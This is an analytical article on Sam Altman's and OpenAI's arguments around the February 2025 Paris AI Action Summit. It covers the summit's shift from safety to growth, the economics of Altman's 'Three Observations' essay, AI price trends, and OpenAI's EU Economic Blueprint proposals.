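# OpenAI and Sam Altman at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit: growth, infrastructure and lighter rules

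## The Paris summit and what Altman said there

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired. It was the third in a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, after Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, spent the days around the summit in Berlin and Paris. He argued that Europe stood to gain a great deal from AI, that it needed far more computing capacity, and that its regulators should think hard about the drawbacks of their rules.

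### From "safety" to "action"

The British government called the first summit, at Bletchley, to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the risks it might pose as it improves. People might use these models to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and developers might lose control of systems that act on their own. As Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on these dangers and gave companies a venue to present their safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing severe risks. The Seoul summit followed with an interim edition of the report and frameworks from more companies.

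France, the next host, changed the summit's name and widened the programme to include innovation and economic opportunity. In July 2024, months before Donald Trump won back the US presidency, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority. Altman was therefore not responsible for the turn towards growth, which his hosts had already chosen.

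Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing as a disappointed member of the AI safety community, judged that the organisers had more or less cut risk out of the programme. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, the scientific report got a back room, and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future) was science fiction. The policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn was more positive in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), describing side events where safety research looked deeper and more varied than before. The two accounts are compatible because safety researchers did meet and talk, but mostly away from the stage where heads of government spoke.

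### Europe's rules and the race to build

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and sets stricter duties for higher levels. It sets further duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Most of the Act did not yet apply in February 2025. Its outright bans had applied since the 2nd of that month, and regulators issued guidance on them that same week. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025) lists two of the banned uses, databases of faces scraped from the internet and police tools that judge a person's criminal risk from biometric data alone. Duties for general-purpose models were to start in August 2025 and the Act was due to apply in full in August 2026, so complaints about its effect on European AI were still largely forecasts.

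Those forecasts had support in a respected European source, the September 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi called for radical reform and €750–800 billion of new investment a year to keep up with the United States and China. He also thought the accumulation of EU rules hurt competitiveness, a point that OpenAI later borrowed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.

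In January 2025, the month before the summit, Trump announced Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centres in the United States, with an initial investment of $100 billion rising to as much as $500 billion. Data centres supply the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run models. Trump also revoked his predecessor's order on oversight of companies developing AI models that month.

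In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that anyone could download for free. It came close to the best American systems at what the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich called a fraction of the cost. Reich thought the release heightened the sense of competition between nations. It also gave Europeans some reason to hope that a latecomer could catch up.

President Emmanuel Macron responded by announcing €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and he advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, put the EU's InvestAI initiative at €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" of AI computing. The €200 billion total is roughly a quarter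 of what Draghi wanted every year, though his figure covered the whole economy.

### The innovation-first stance

Much of what Altman and others said in Paris goes by labels like "pro-innovation", which run together things that a person can accept or reject one at a time. The innovation-first stance, as a definite position, consists of three claims:

1. Opportunity should lead the agenda when governments discuss AI.
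2. Governments should help to build AI capacity: data centres, electricity, chips and trained people.
3. Rules should be fewer or simpler.

Emphasising growth, infrastructure or lighter rules does not by itself imply less safety work. A government can open a summit by talking about growth and still pay for an institute that tests dangerous models, and the institute can run its tests in a subsidised data centre. The effect of lighter rules depends on which rules change. Merging two overlapping reporting duties need not reduce safety, but removing a duty to test models before release might reduce it a lot. In one speech in Paris, von der Leyen promised investment and less red tape and also insisted that AI "has to be safe".

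In practice, the topics still compete for attention because a two-day summit has limited time, and those that lose out can end up in the back room that Ó hÉigeartaigh complains about.

### The order of events

OpenAI made its case over five days in February and set out its detailed proposals in April.

- **7 February.** OpenAI (2025) publishes a post on the coming summit, with economic growth in its first sentence and an update on its safety pledges further down. Altman joins a panel at the Technical University of Berlin and, in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman envisions Stargate-like programme for Europe* (2025), says he would "love" to do a Stargate Europe.
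- **8 February.** *Le Monde* runs an op-ed in which Altman urges European regulators to weigh the consequences of their decisions, as Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations* recounts.
- **9 February.** Altman posts "Three Observations", an essay on the economics of AI, on his blog.
- **10 and 11 February.** The summit takes place. Altman speaks on the second day.
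- **Early April.** OpenAI releases its EU Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals for the Union. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe*, reports the release on 8 April.

Before the summit, OpenAI said in its February post that it would publish the Blueprint after a round of events in Paris, London and Brussels. It did so about two months after the summit. The Blueprint is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wanted by April, which may not be quite what Altman was asking for in February.

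### Vance's speech and Altman's praise

On the morning of 11 February the US vice president, JD Vance, addressed the summit for about fifteen minutes in his first major policy speech in office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the technology would create jobs for American workers. He wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He attacked the EU's content and privacy laws by name and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, which belonged to those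 who built power plants and chip factories.

Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. He named no company, but the warning applied to the large AI companies, and OpenAI, with 300 million weekly ChatGPT users, was among the largest.

Vance ended his remarks more softly, acknowledging that not all safety concerns disappear but saying the moment called for a focus on the chance to catch "lightning in a bottle" (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*).

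Altman spoke a few hours later at Station F, a large startup campus across the city that hosted the summit's Business Day. Someone asked what companies should do to benefit from the new models. According to Fox News (2025), he replied that Vance had said "a lot of things that I really liked" and singled out "just the scale of the economic opportunity". He called Vance's "lightning in a bottle" a great phrase and compared the moment to the start of the Industrial Revolution or of the internet.

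So the passage he praised was about economic opportunity, not deregulation. That supports the first claim of the innovation-first stance but does not bear on the third. The omission is weak evidence, since "a lot of things" may well have included the attack on regulation, and Altman had reasons to be warm in general. Trump had launched Stargate only three weeks before. *Sam Altman credits Trump for ‘vibe shift’ in Silicon Valley* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman had also told a podcast before the summit that Silicon Valley had undergone a "vibe shift" since Trump took office. Still, the praise was more than politeness, because in March OpenAI (2025) cited the Paris speech at the start of its proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, this time for the aim of maintaining American leadership.

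Altman's clearest statement on regulation in Paris came in an interview with Sky News. Asked about further rules, he said Europeans could decide whatever they wanted "but they don't have to regulate more", and that they would have to balance AI's potential against its risks. In that answer he argued against adding rules but did not call for removing any.

### The rest of the Station F talk

Altman advised companies either to do existing work more cheaply with AI, for example with software engineering agents, or to build new products around what the models could now do. He thought too many people were still imagining last year's AI. For the first option, Business Today's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports his estimate that 50 cents of compute could do work worth $500 or more. That thousand-to-one ratio leaves out the cost of having someone set the task and check the result, which for many kinds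 of work would be most of the remaining cost.

He also told the audience that a recent OpenAI model could perform a "low single-digit percentage" of all economic tasks. The model was evidently Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up its findings, because Altman had posted nearly the same figure about it the week before. In that post he called the estimate a "very approximate vibe", according to Every's *Does OpenAI’s Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025). A real measurement would need a list of the economy's tasks, a way of weighting them and a standard for doing each one properly, none of which his estimate had. Every calculated that if each task stood for a job and the share were 5 per cent, the figure would represent 8.2 million American workers. But most jobs are made up of many tasks, so an agent that can do one task in twenty might slightly change many jobs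 without replacing anyone outright. The figure is best read as Altman's impression of the pace of progress.

Altman suggested that AI that cured cancer or solved fusion energy would matter far more than AI that wrote better code. He praised French engineering and said that OpenAI's Paris office would grow considerably. AFP's *‘We have a mission’* (2025) quotes him as saying "We are not for sale" in response to the $97.4 billion bid that Elon Musk's group of investors had just made for the nonprofit behind OpenAI.

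Other OpenAI staff were meanwhile talking to governments. *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’* (Hersey, 2025) reports that at a briefing on the sidelines of the summit, they presented the company's services as "democratic AI", an alternative to the "autocratic AI" that states might otherwise run. OpenAI executives also told Axios that government leaders privately cared more about getting massive data centres than about safety, according to *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. The executives had data centres to promote, so their account should be treated with some caution, but the interest was real enough for OpenAI to build a programme on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later traced "OpenAI for Countries" to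 governments that had asked in Paris about a Stargate of their own.

### The declaration and the objections

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories pledged to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable for the planet. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones on frontier models.

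The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported during the summit that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk but mentions the other two repeatedly. Observers also suspected that the language on inclusion put the Americans off. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2* attributes both refusals to fear of restrictive regulation, which is hard to square with Britain's statement, since Britain seems to have objected that the declaration had too little substance.

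Executives were mostly upbeat despite the missing signatures. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out" and that every generation wrongly expects new technology to make its children's lives worse. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, wanted Europeans to adopt AI faster. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work founded modern AI, replied on X that the science showed major risks, that their timescale demanded much more serious attention from world leaders, and that the summit had missed its chance to give them that attention. Pichai's case rests instead on the record of earlier technologies. That record is good, but it is little guide to a system that might act against its makers' wishes, which was the main concern at the Bletchley summit.

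Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also wanted "greater focus and urgency". He asked for the next summit to centre on AI's risks, the economic transition and the need for democracies to keep their lead. Vance or Altman could have made the last point, so Amodei was objecting to what Paris had left out, which he could do without rejecting the case for building.

Vance's remark about incumbents could be used to dismiss Amodei, since a leading company might welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Reich thought DeepSeek had disproved that suspicion, because a newcomer had just reached the frontier anyway. But DeepSeek showed only that safety advocacy had not kept competitors out up to then, when rules were light or not yet in force. Heavier rules might still do so. Still, a rule that suits an incumbent can also protect the public, and Bengio, who was not running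 an AI company, was asking for much the same thing as Amodei.

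## The economic argument of "Three Observations"

Altman posted "Three Observations" on his personal blog just before the summit opened. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought it read rather like a set of official OpenAI talking points. Its subject is AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which Altman calls a weakly defined term. He takes it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Near the start he gives a short economic argument, which runs as follows:

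1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly compute and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The "socioeconomic value" of linear increases in intelligence is super-exponential.

He concludes that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

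### Why the third premise carries the conclusion

On its own, the first premise is discouraging for investors. Write R for resources and I for intelligence, and let I = log10(R). Intelligence then goes up by one step whenever resources grow tenfold, so every step costs ten times as much as the one before. Whether anyone should pay for the next step depends on how fast value grows with I. Here are three possibilities, in arbitrary units:

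| Resources (R) | Intelligence (I) | Value if 2^I | Value if 10^I | Value if 2^(I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 16 | 10,000 | 65,536 |

If value is 2^I, where I is intelligence, it grows exponentially but the investment is still poor, because tenfold spending only doubles the value. If value is 10^I, it grows in proportion to spending. Returns rise only if value grows faster than that. Altman's argument therefore depends on value growing super-exponentially, because such growth eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential.

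The word "eventually" matters because value per unit of resources, shown in the last column, falls from 0.20 to 0.16 before rising to 0.51 and then 6.55. An investor judging by the second step would wrongly conclude that the investment was a bad one. So neither present losses nor present gains in the AI industry would settle whether the third premise is true.

Altman gives no data or mechanism to support this premise, and he does not define a unit of intelligence, so it is unclear what a "linear" increase means. Stretching or compressing the scale of intelligence could move the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 1 or back. An investor needs to know how value depends on resources, and intelligence does not appear in that calculation.

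The second premise does not by itself justify growing investment. If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a constant budget buys one more step every year. Cheaper AI justifies more spending only if people respond by using much more of it. Total spending rises after a tenfold fall in price only if use grows more than tenfold.

### Scaling

The first premise has decent support, at least for performance on tests. The "scaling laws" that Altman cites originally described how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers add compute and data. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, follow a similar pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, draw on earlier work in which scores rise with the logarithm of compute until they near the maximum. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the researchers found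 that performance improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test fixed, because much of the progress had come from spending more on each answer.

Some uses of compute improve a model more than others, however. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks, gives poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

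The research group Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that the charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms had probably made the curve steeper since then. I = log(R) still holds as a rough description despite this dispute, but Altman's claim that "arbitrary amounts of money" buy predictable gains is too strong, because it doesn't specify which resource the money buys or how long the same spending will produce the same gains.

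### Has the price fallen tenfold a year?

Altman compares his second premise with Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months. That is an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Over three years, it amounts to a fourfold improvement, compared with a thousandfold at Altman's rate.

As evidence, Altman says the price per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies bill) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices show a much smaller drop. *Pricing* lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at $5 and $15, which are sixfold and fourfold decreases.

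Altman almost certainly had GPT-4o mini in mind, a smaller model released that July at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Those prices are 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's, an average of 150. Whether mini offers the same "level of AI" is arguable. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports that the model beat GPT-4 on a public leaderboard of chat preferences, which is a fairly narrow test. A 150-fold drop over the sixteen months from GPT-4's release is about 43-fold a year. The sixfold drop to GPT-4o itself, over fourteen months, is a little under fivefold a year. Altman's general claim of a tenfold yearly drop lies between these two rates, so it was more reasonable than the example he chose for it.

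Researchers have since measured the decline more carefully, and their answers depend mostly on what they hold fixed. One method is to pick a benchmark score and track the lowest cost of reaching it. An early Epoch AI estimate found that this fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of running the whole test rather than the price per token, because newer reasoning models write out long workings and use far more tokens per answer. For the models that offered the best performance for the money between April 2024 and November 2025, they found that the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks. Altman's figure holds up well by this method.

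It holds up much less well for the market as a whole. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built something closer to an official price index from thousands of posted prices, adjusted statistically for each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, which is close to Moore's law. The estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 59% a year), and list prices leave out discounts. The index did not fall over the first seven months of 2026, and Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

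*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady decline. OpenAI's list prices fit this pattern. GPT-5 costs $1.25 per million input tokens, and GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship, costs $10. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

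So the second premise is about right for a buyer who is content with last year's performance and buys the cheapest model that provides it, but a buyer who always wants the best model may pay more each year.

### Use, spending and value

The rest of the second premise, that lower prices lead to much more use, has come true, but the extra use has not affected spending as the argument requires. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to data from the financial technology company Ramp. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that by late November use had surged but spending on AI had slowed sharply. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending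 fastest, because a fairly cheap model could now do a lot of work.

This is about the closest current evidence comes to testing the third premise, and it counts mildly against the premise. If every step up in intelligence were worth far more than the last, the heaviest users should be the most eager to pay for the best model. But prices can fall without the models becoming less valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices to win customers from each other, and a firm that gets the same work for less money keeps the difference. The cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, also rose during 2026, which suggests that demand for compute has not collapsed.

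The third premise concerns socioeconomic value, but the conclusion concerns investment, and private investors need revenue. Altman himself suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy and whose gains are "very widely distributed". He adds that people do not think much about transistor companies. That outcome would be good for the public but awkward for investors, because AI can be enormously valuable to society without much of that value reaching the people who paid for the data centres.

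The conclusion has held up well as a forecast so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Altman went further in a September 2025 post, "Abundant Intelligence", where he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week and described more compute as "the literal key to increasing revenue". The rise in spending shows that investors have acted as if something like premise 3 were true. They may be right, but their confidence is not independent evidence, particularly when much of it rests on forecasts by people like Altman.

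### The virtual co-worker

Altman's most specific forecast in the essay is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He expects a software engineering agent to eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a lot of human supervision, and would be surprisingly bad at some things.

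By late 2026 most of this looks right. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and their weaknesses are much as he described. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Two of Anthropic's models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is a harder test than the one Altman set, because Epoch's work is research rather than routine programming. The limit he predicted on new ideas has held up least well. He dropped it within four months, predicting in June 2025 that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and they did, most clearly in mathematics.

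Altman then asks readers to imagine a thousand such agents, or a million, in every field of knowledge work. This is the essay's most persuasive passage on economic value, but it does not support the third premise. A million junior engineers are valuable because they are cheap and numerous, which illustrates the second premise. An example supporting the third would show that making one agent somewhat cleverer multiplies its value.

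### Safety and power

The last part of the essay discusses who will control AI and gain from it. Altman writes that many at OpenAI expect to give people more control over the technology than in the past, "including open-sourcing more", and to accept trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment. Open-sourcing a model means publishing it so that anyone can run and alter it. A week earlier, in a Reddit discussion that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman had said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing its models. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open-sourcing was not the company's highest priority.

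Altman says OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety will probably be unpopular, but he does not name any of them. As AGI gets closer, he wants to lean towards empowerment, because the other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance.

That is a real danger, and concentrated control over AI would make it worse. But Altman's two paths leave out other risks and options. Wide access to powerful models would also help people who want to commit cyberattacks or build weapons, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Empowering individuals also does nothing about a system that escapes its makers' control. A government could protect citizens from surveillance and still require developers to test models before release, so the trade-off between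 safety and freedom is often less direct than Altman suggests.

Altman is more worried about inequality than his reputation for optimism might suggest. He writes that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not guarantee more equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He thinks this may call for early intervention, and raises the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. At a dollar a day for eight billion people, this would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. If prices really fell tenfold annually, the same amount of AI would cost $2.9 billion a year after three years, which helps to explain why he thinks relentlessly cutting the cost of intelligence might work just as well.

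Cheap access to AI would not settle the balance of power between capital and labour, though. A worker with an excellent AI model still has little bargaining power if the employer can replace them with the same model. Altman's suggestion addresses who can use AI but not who earns the income from it, which was his worry.

### From investment to lighter rules

Altman mentions neither Europe nor the summit in the essay. Journalists still read it in that context, as BGR did on the summit's first day in *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025). His only comment on government is that public policy and collective opinion about how to bring AGI into society "matter a lot". He does not argue that there are too many rules, and his remark about unpopular limitations implies that he expects some new rules.

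If all three observations are true, they support investment. They are not enough to justify even government help with data centres, since investors who expect rising returns should be willing to pay for their own. A government might still have to provide permits and grid connections that money alone cannot buy quickly.

The argument for lighter regulation depends on the further premise that rules delay or deter the investment. Altman made that case about Europe elsewhere, but it requires evidence about European rules, which a general theory of AI economics cannot supply. What the rules prevent also matters, because a rule can reduce investment and still be worth having.

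Altman's economics makes a better case against slow rules than against expensive ones. The third premise weakens the common complaint about compliance costs, because the more valuable each step in intelligence is, the less those costs should deter anyone. A cost of €10 million might sink a project with thin margins, but it would hardly matter to one whose returns were about to multiply. A rule that keeps a product off the market for a year, however, forfeits a year of that value, although buyers who wait may get the same performance for much less.

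## What OpenAI asked of Europe: infrastructure and simpler rules

In 2025, OpenAI promised to comply with the AI Act and asked for simplification, which can mean, for example, merging duties that overlap. By January 2026 it also welcomed a delay. Its public proposals did not include repeal.

### Berlin and *Le Monde*

When asked about the AI Act on the Berlin panel of 7 February 2025, Altman said OpenAI would "comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people", AFP reports. He granted that different regulatory regimes have their benefits but warned of "economic impacts that will become societal impacts". He also wanted to launch products in Europe as quickly as in the rest of the world. He named no provision he wanted to change.

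Reuters reports that Altman said on the same panel that Europeans would set their own rules and OpenAI would obey "whatever they are". PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, adds that he said his hoped-for Stargate Europe would depend on the EU's regulations. These statements are compatible, because OpenAI can obey any rules Europe chooses for the products it sells there and still build its data centres elsewhere.

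Altman pressed regulators a little harder in *Le Monde* the next day. According to Asia Business Daily, he placed AI at the centre of the EU's struggle for its economic future and asked the officials applying AI rules to consider what opportunities might be lost through their decisions while others moved ahead. That is a fair request, but a regulator would have to count both the products that companies decided not to launch and the harms that rules prevented, since neither is visible.

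Altman presented France as a model for other countries. He praised its spending on talent and research, its computing infrastructure and its nuclear power, and doubted whether the EU as a whole would do the same. France is an awkward example for a critic of EU rules, because French companies are subject to the same AI Act and data protection law as companies elsewhere in the EU. Altman also credited French policies that let businesses thrive, but he mostly praised investment and electricity, which supports the case for public help with infrastructure better than the case for changing EU law.

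### The Blueprint's proposals

The EU Economic Blueprint of April 2025 was much more specific. OpenAI organised it around four principles: secure the chips, data, energy and talent that AI needs; streamline EU rules; spread the use of AI across the economy; and build AI responsibly, in line with European values. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* goes through the full document. These are the main proposals with a number or a date:

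| Proposal | Target |
|---|---|
| AI Compute Scaling Plan | At least 300% more EU computing capacity by 2030 |
| AI Accelerator Fund | €1 billion for pilot projects |
| 100 Million AI Citizens | Basic AI skills for 100 million people by 2030, through free online courses |
| Green AI Grid | Carbon-neutral AI infrastructure across the EU by 2030, with faster approval of renewable energy |
| AI Data Spaces | Shared data on health, industry and the environment, along with public data, by 2027 |
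| Start-up legal structure | One set of company, tax and compliance rules for the whole EU by 2026 |
| AI Readiness Officers | One in each member state by 2027 |

An increase of 300% means four times the original capacity, although PYMNTS described it as a tripling. heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* reports that the EU already planned to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, so OpenAI was asking for a somewhat larger increase on a somewhat shorter schedule.

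Even the fourfold target is modest for this industry. It means growth of about 32% a year over five years, while OpenAI's own spending on compute has been roughly tripling annually. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, and that share could shrink even if Europe meets OpenAI's target.

OpenAI wanted most of the new capacity to be for inference and spread around the continent, so that users would get quick answers. It presented this as a complement to the EU's "AI factories", which focus on training. The proposal makes sense if the aim is to get more people using AI, because a hospital that wants to summarise patient records does not need to train a model. It also suits OpenAI, which needs inference capacity to serve European customers. A European company trying to build a rival model also needs a lot of training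 capacity.

The other figures vary widely in ambition. The €1 billion fund is 0.5 per cent of the €200 billion the Commission had announced in Paris, while 100 million people is more than a fifth of the EU's population. Under the fourth principle, OpenAI proposed an annual AI Awareness Day, a prize for responsible innovation and a voluntary code for child-friendly design, which would require little of AI companies.

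### How much of a "reset"?

In the Blueprint, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called on EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI". OpenAI counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators across the 27 member states. Yet it supported the AI Act's central goal of making AI systems safe, and asked for a "Digital Simplification Package".

So the Blueprint is a call for simpler rules, though some of its language goes further. As PYMNTS summarises it, OpenAI wanted the EU to keep the rules that boost AI growth and revise those that do not. Taken literally, that would open most protective rules to revision. For example, to protect people, the EU banned databases of faces scraped from the internet, and whether that ban is a good one has little to do with whether it helps the AI industry grow.

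OpenAI's concrete complaint was the narrower one that it had faced demands from several national data protection authorities. Italy's had fined it millions of euros in 2024. This is a reasonable objection to fragmented regulation, since a single market is much less useful if a company has to satisfy each country separately. But it is a weak objection to the AI Act. The Italian authority enforces data protection law, so simplifying the AI Act would not have prevented the fine, and a single European regulator might have imposed it too.

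### "Democratic AI"

At OpenAI's briefing in Paris, Lehane gave the geopolitical argument behind this slogan. As Hersey reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only the United States and "the CCP-led China" can build AI at scale.
2. One of them will therefore build the "rails" on which the rest of the world's AI runs.
3. American rails would carry democratic values and Chinese rails authoritarian ones.
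4. Other democracies should therefore build on American technology.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would probably offer its government services first to close partners such as NATO members. Four months later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) urged the Commission to be ambitious about its gigafactories. It also said the larger purpose of the building programme was to ensure that AI around the world was "based on American rather than PRC technology" and to reindustrialise the United States.

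If only two countries can build AI at scale, Europe cannot supply the most capable models. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of AI "by Europe, in Europe, for Europe" in OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2025), unless "by Europe" means European products built on models from elsewhere. OpenAI seems to have meant roughly that. The Blueprint's success stories include start-ups such as Synthflow, Pigment and Brainly, which compete globally with services that run on OpenAI's technology.

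The Decoder concluded that Europe could end up mainly as a sales market and infrastructure provider for American AI. It found many demands in the Blueprint but few firm commitments from OpenAI, and noted that the company wanted strict export controls in America but liberalisation in Europe. Those two requests conflict less than they seem to, because both would spread American AI among allies and keep the best of it from China. But that is an American strategy, and Europeans might reasonably want something else from their industrial policy.

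OpenAI can reply that Europe gets good models now, on terms that increasingly suit Europeans. The day before the Berlin panel, the company announced that some European customers could store and process their data inside the EU. It later joined the German software company SAP and SAP's subsidiary Delos in "OpenAI for Germany", which offers AI to the public sector in a locally governed environment. A report from the French research institute Ifri (2025) gives this approach some independent support. It warns that American dominance could lead to long-term decline in Europe, but advises Europeans to drop the "illusion of total technological independence" and use the American companies' resources while building up their own.

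Local hosting determines where the data is stored, but it gives Europeans no say over what the model costs, how its makers change it, or whether the US government will always let them sell it. The third step of Lehane's argument is weakest here, because building a model in a democracy makes its makers accountable, at most, to that country's voters, and Europeans don't vote in American elections.

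Europe also has more options than Lehane suggested. Mistral trains its own models in France. Because DeepSeek let anyone download its model, a European company could run and modify a Chinese system on its own servers without depending on a Chinese supplier. Lehane was largely right about scale, which neither option gives Europe, but a country can do a lot with models that are somewhat behind the best.

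Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute argued in an op-ed cited by PYMNTS that weaker AI regulation would strengthen the American giants, and that Europe would do better to enforce its competition law. But the giants may not gain most from simpler rules, since overlapping paperwork burdens a start-up with two lawyers more than it burdens OpenAI. Their argument is stronger against removing the duties that apply only to the largest developers.

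### From the code of practice to a later timetable

Later in 2025 OpenAI followed through on its promise to comply by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. These duties concern OpenAI more directly than anything else in the Act. OpenAI was the first American developer to sign the code, according to its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026).

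In September OpenAI and the lobby group Allied for Startups gathered 63 people in Brussels, including officials from the EU and national governments, and gave them four hours to draft policies for spreading AI. Their paper, *Hacktivate AI*, contains 20 proposals. One would let small and medium-sized firms that are adopting or developing AI for the first time delay compliance with the AI Act until 2030, except in high-risk sectors such as healthcare.

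It would be unfair to treat the grace period as OpenAI's own request, though. The report carries a disclaimer that its proposals are not an official position of either organiser. When OpenAI announced the report in *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe* (2025), it highlighted learning accounts, a network of AI champions, a shared hub for governments and "Relentless Harmonisation" of the single market, but not the grace period. Three months later, OpenAI made the learning accounts its own recommendation in its second Blueprint, which also left out the grace period.

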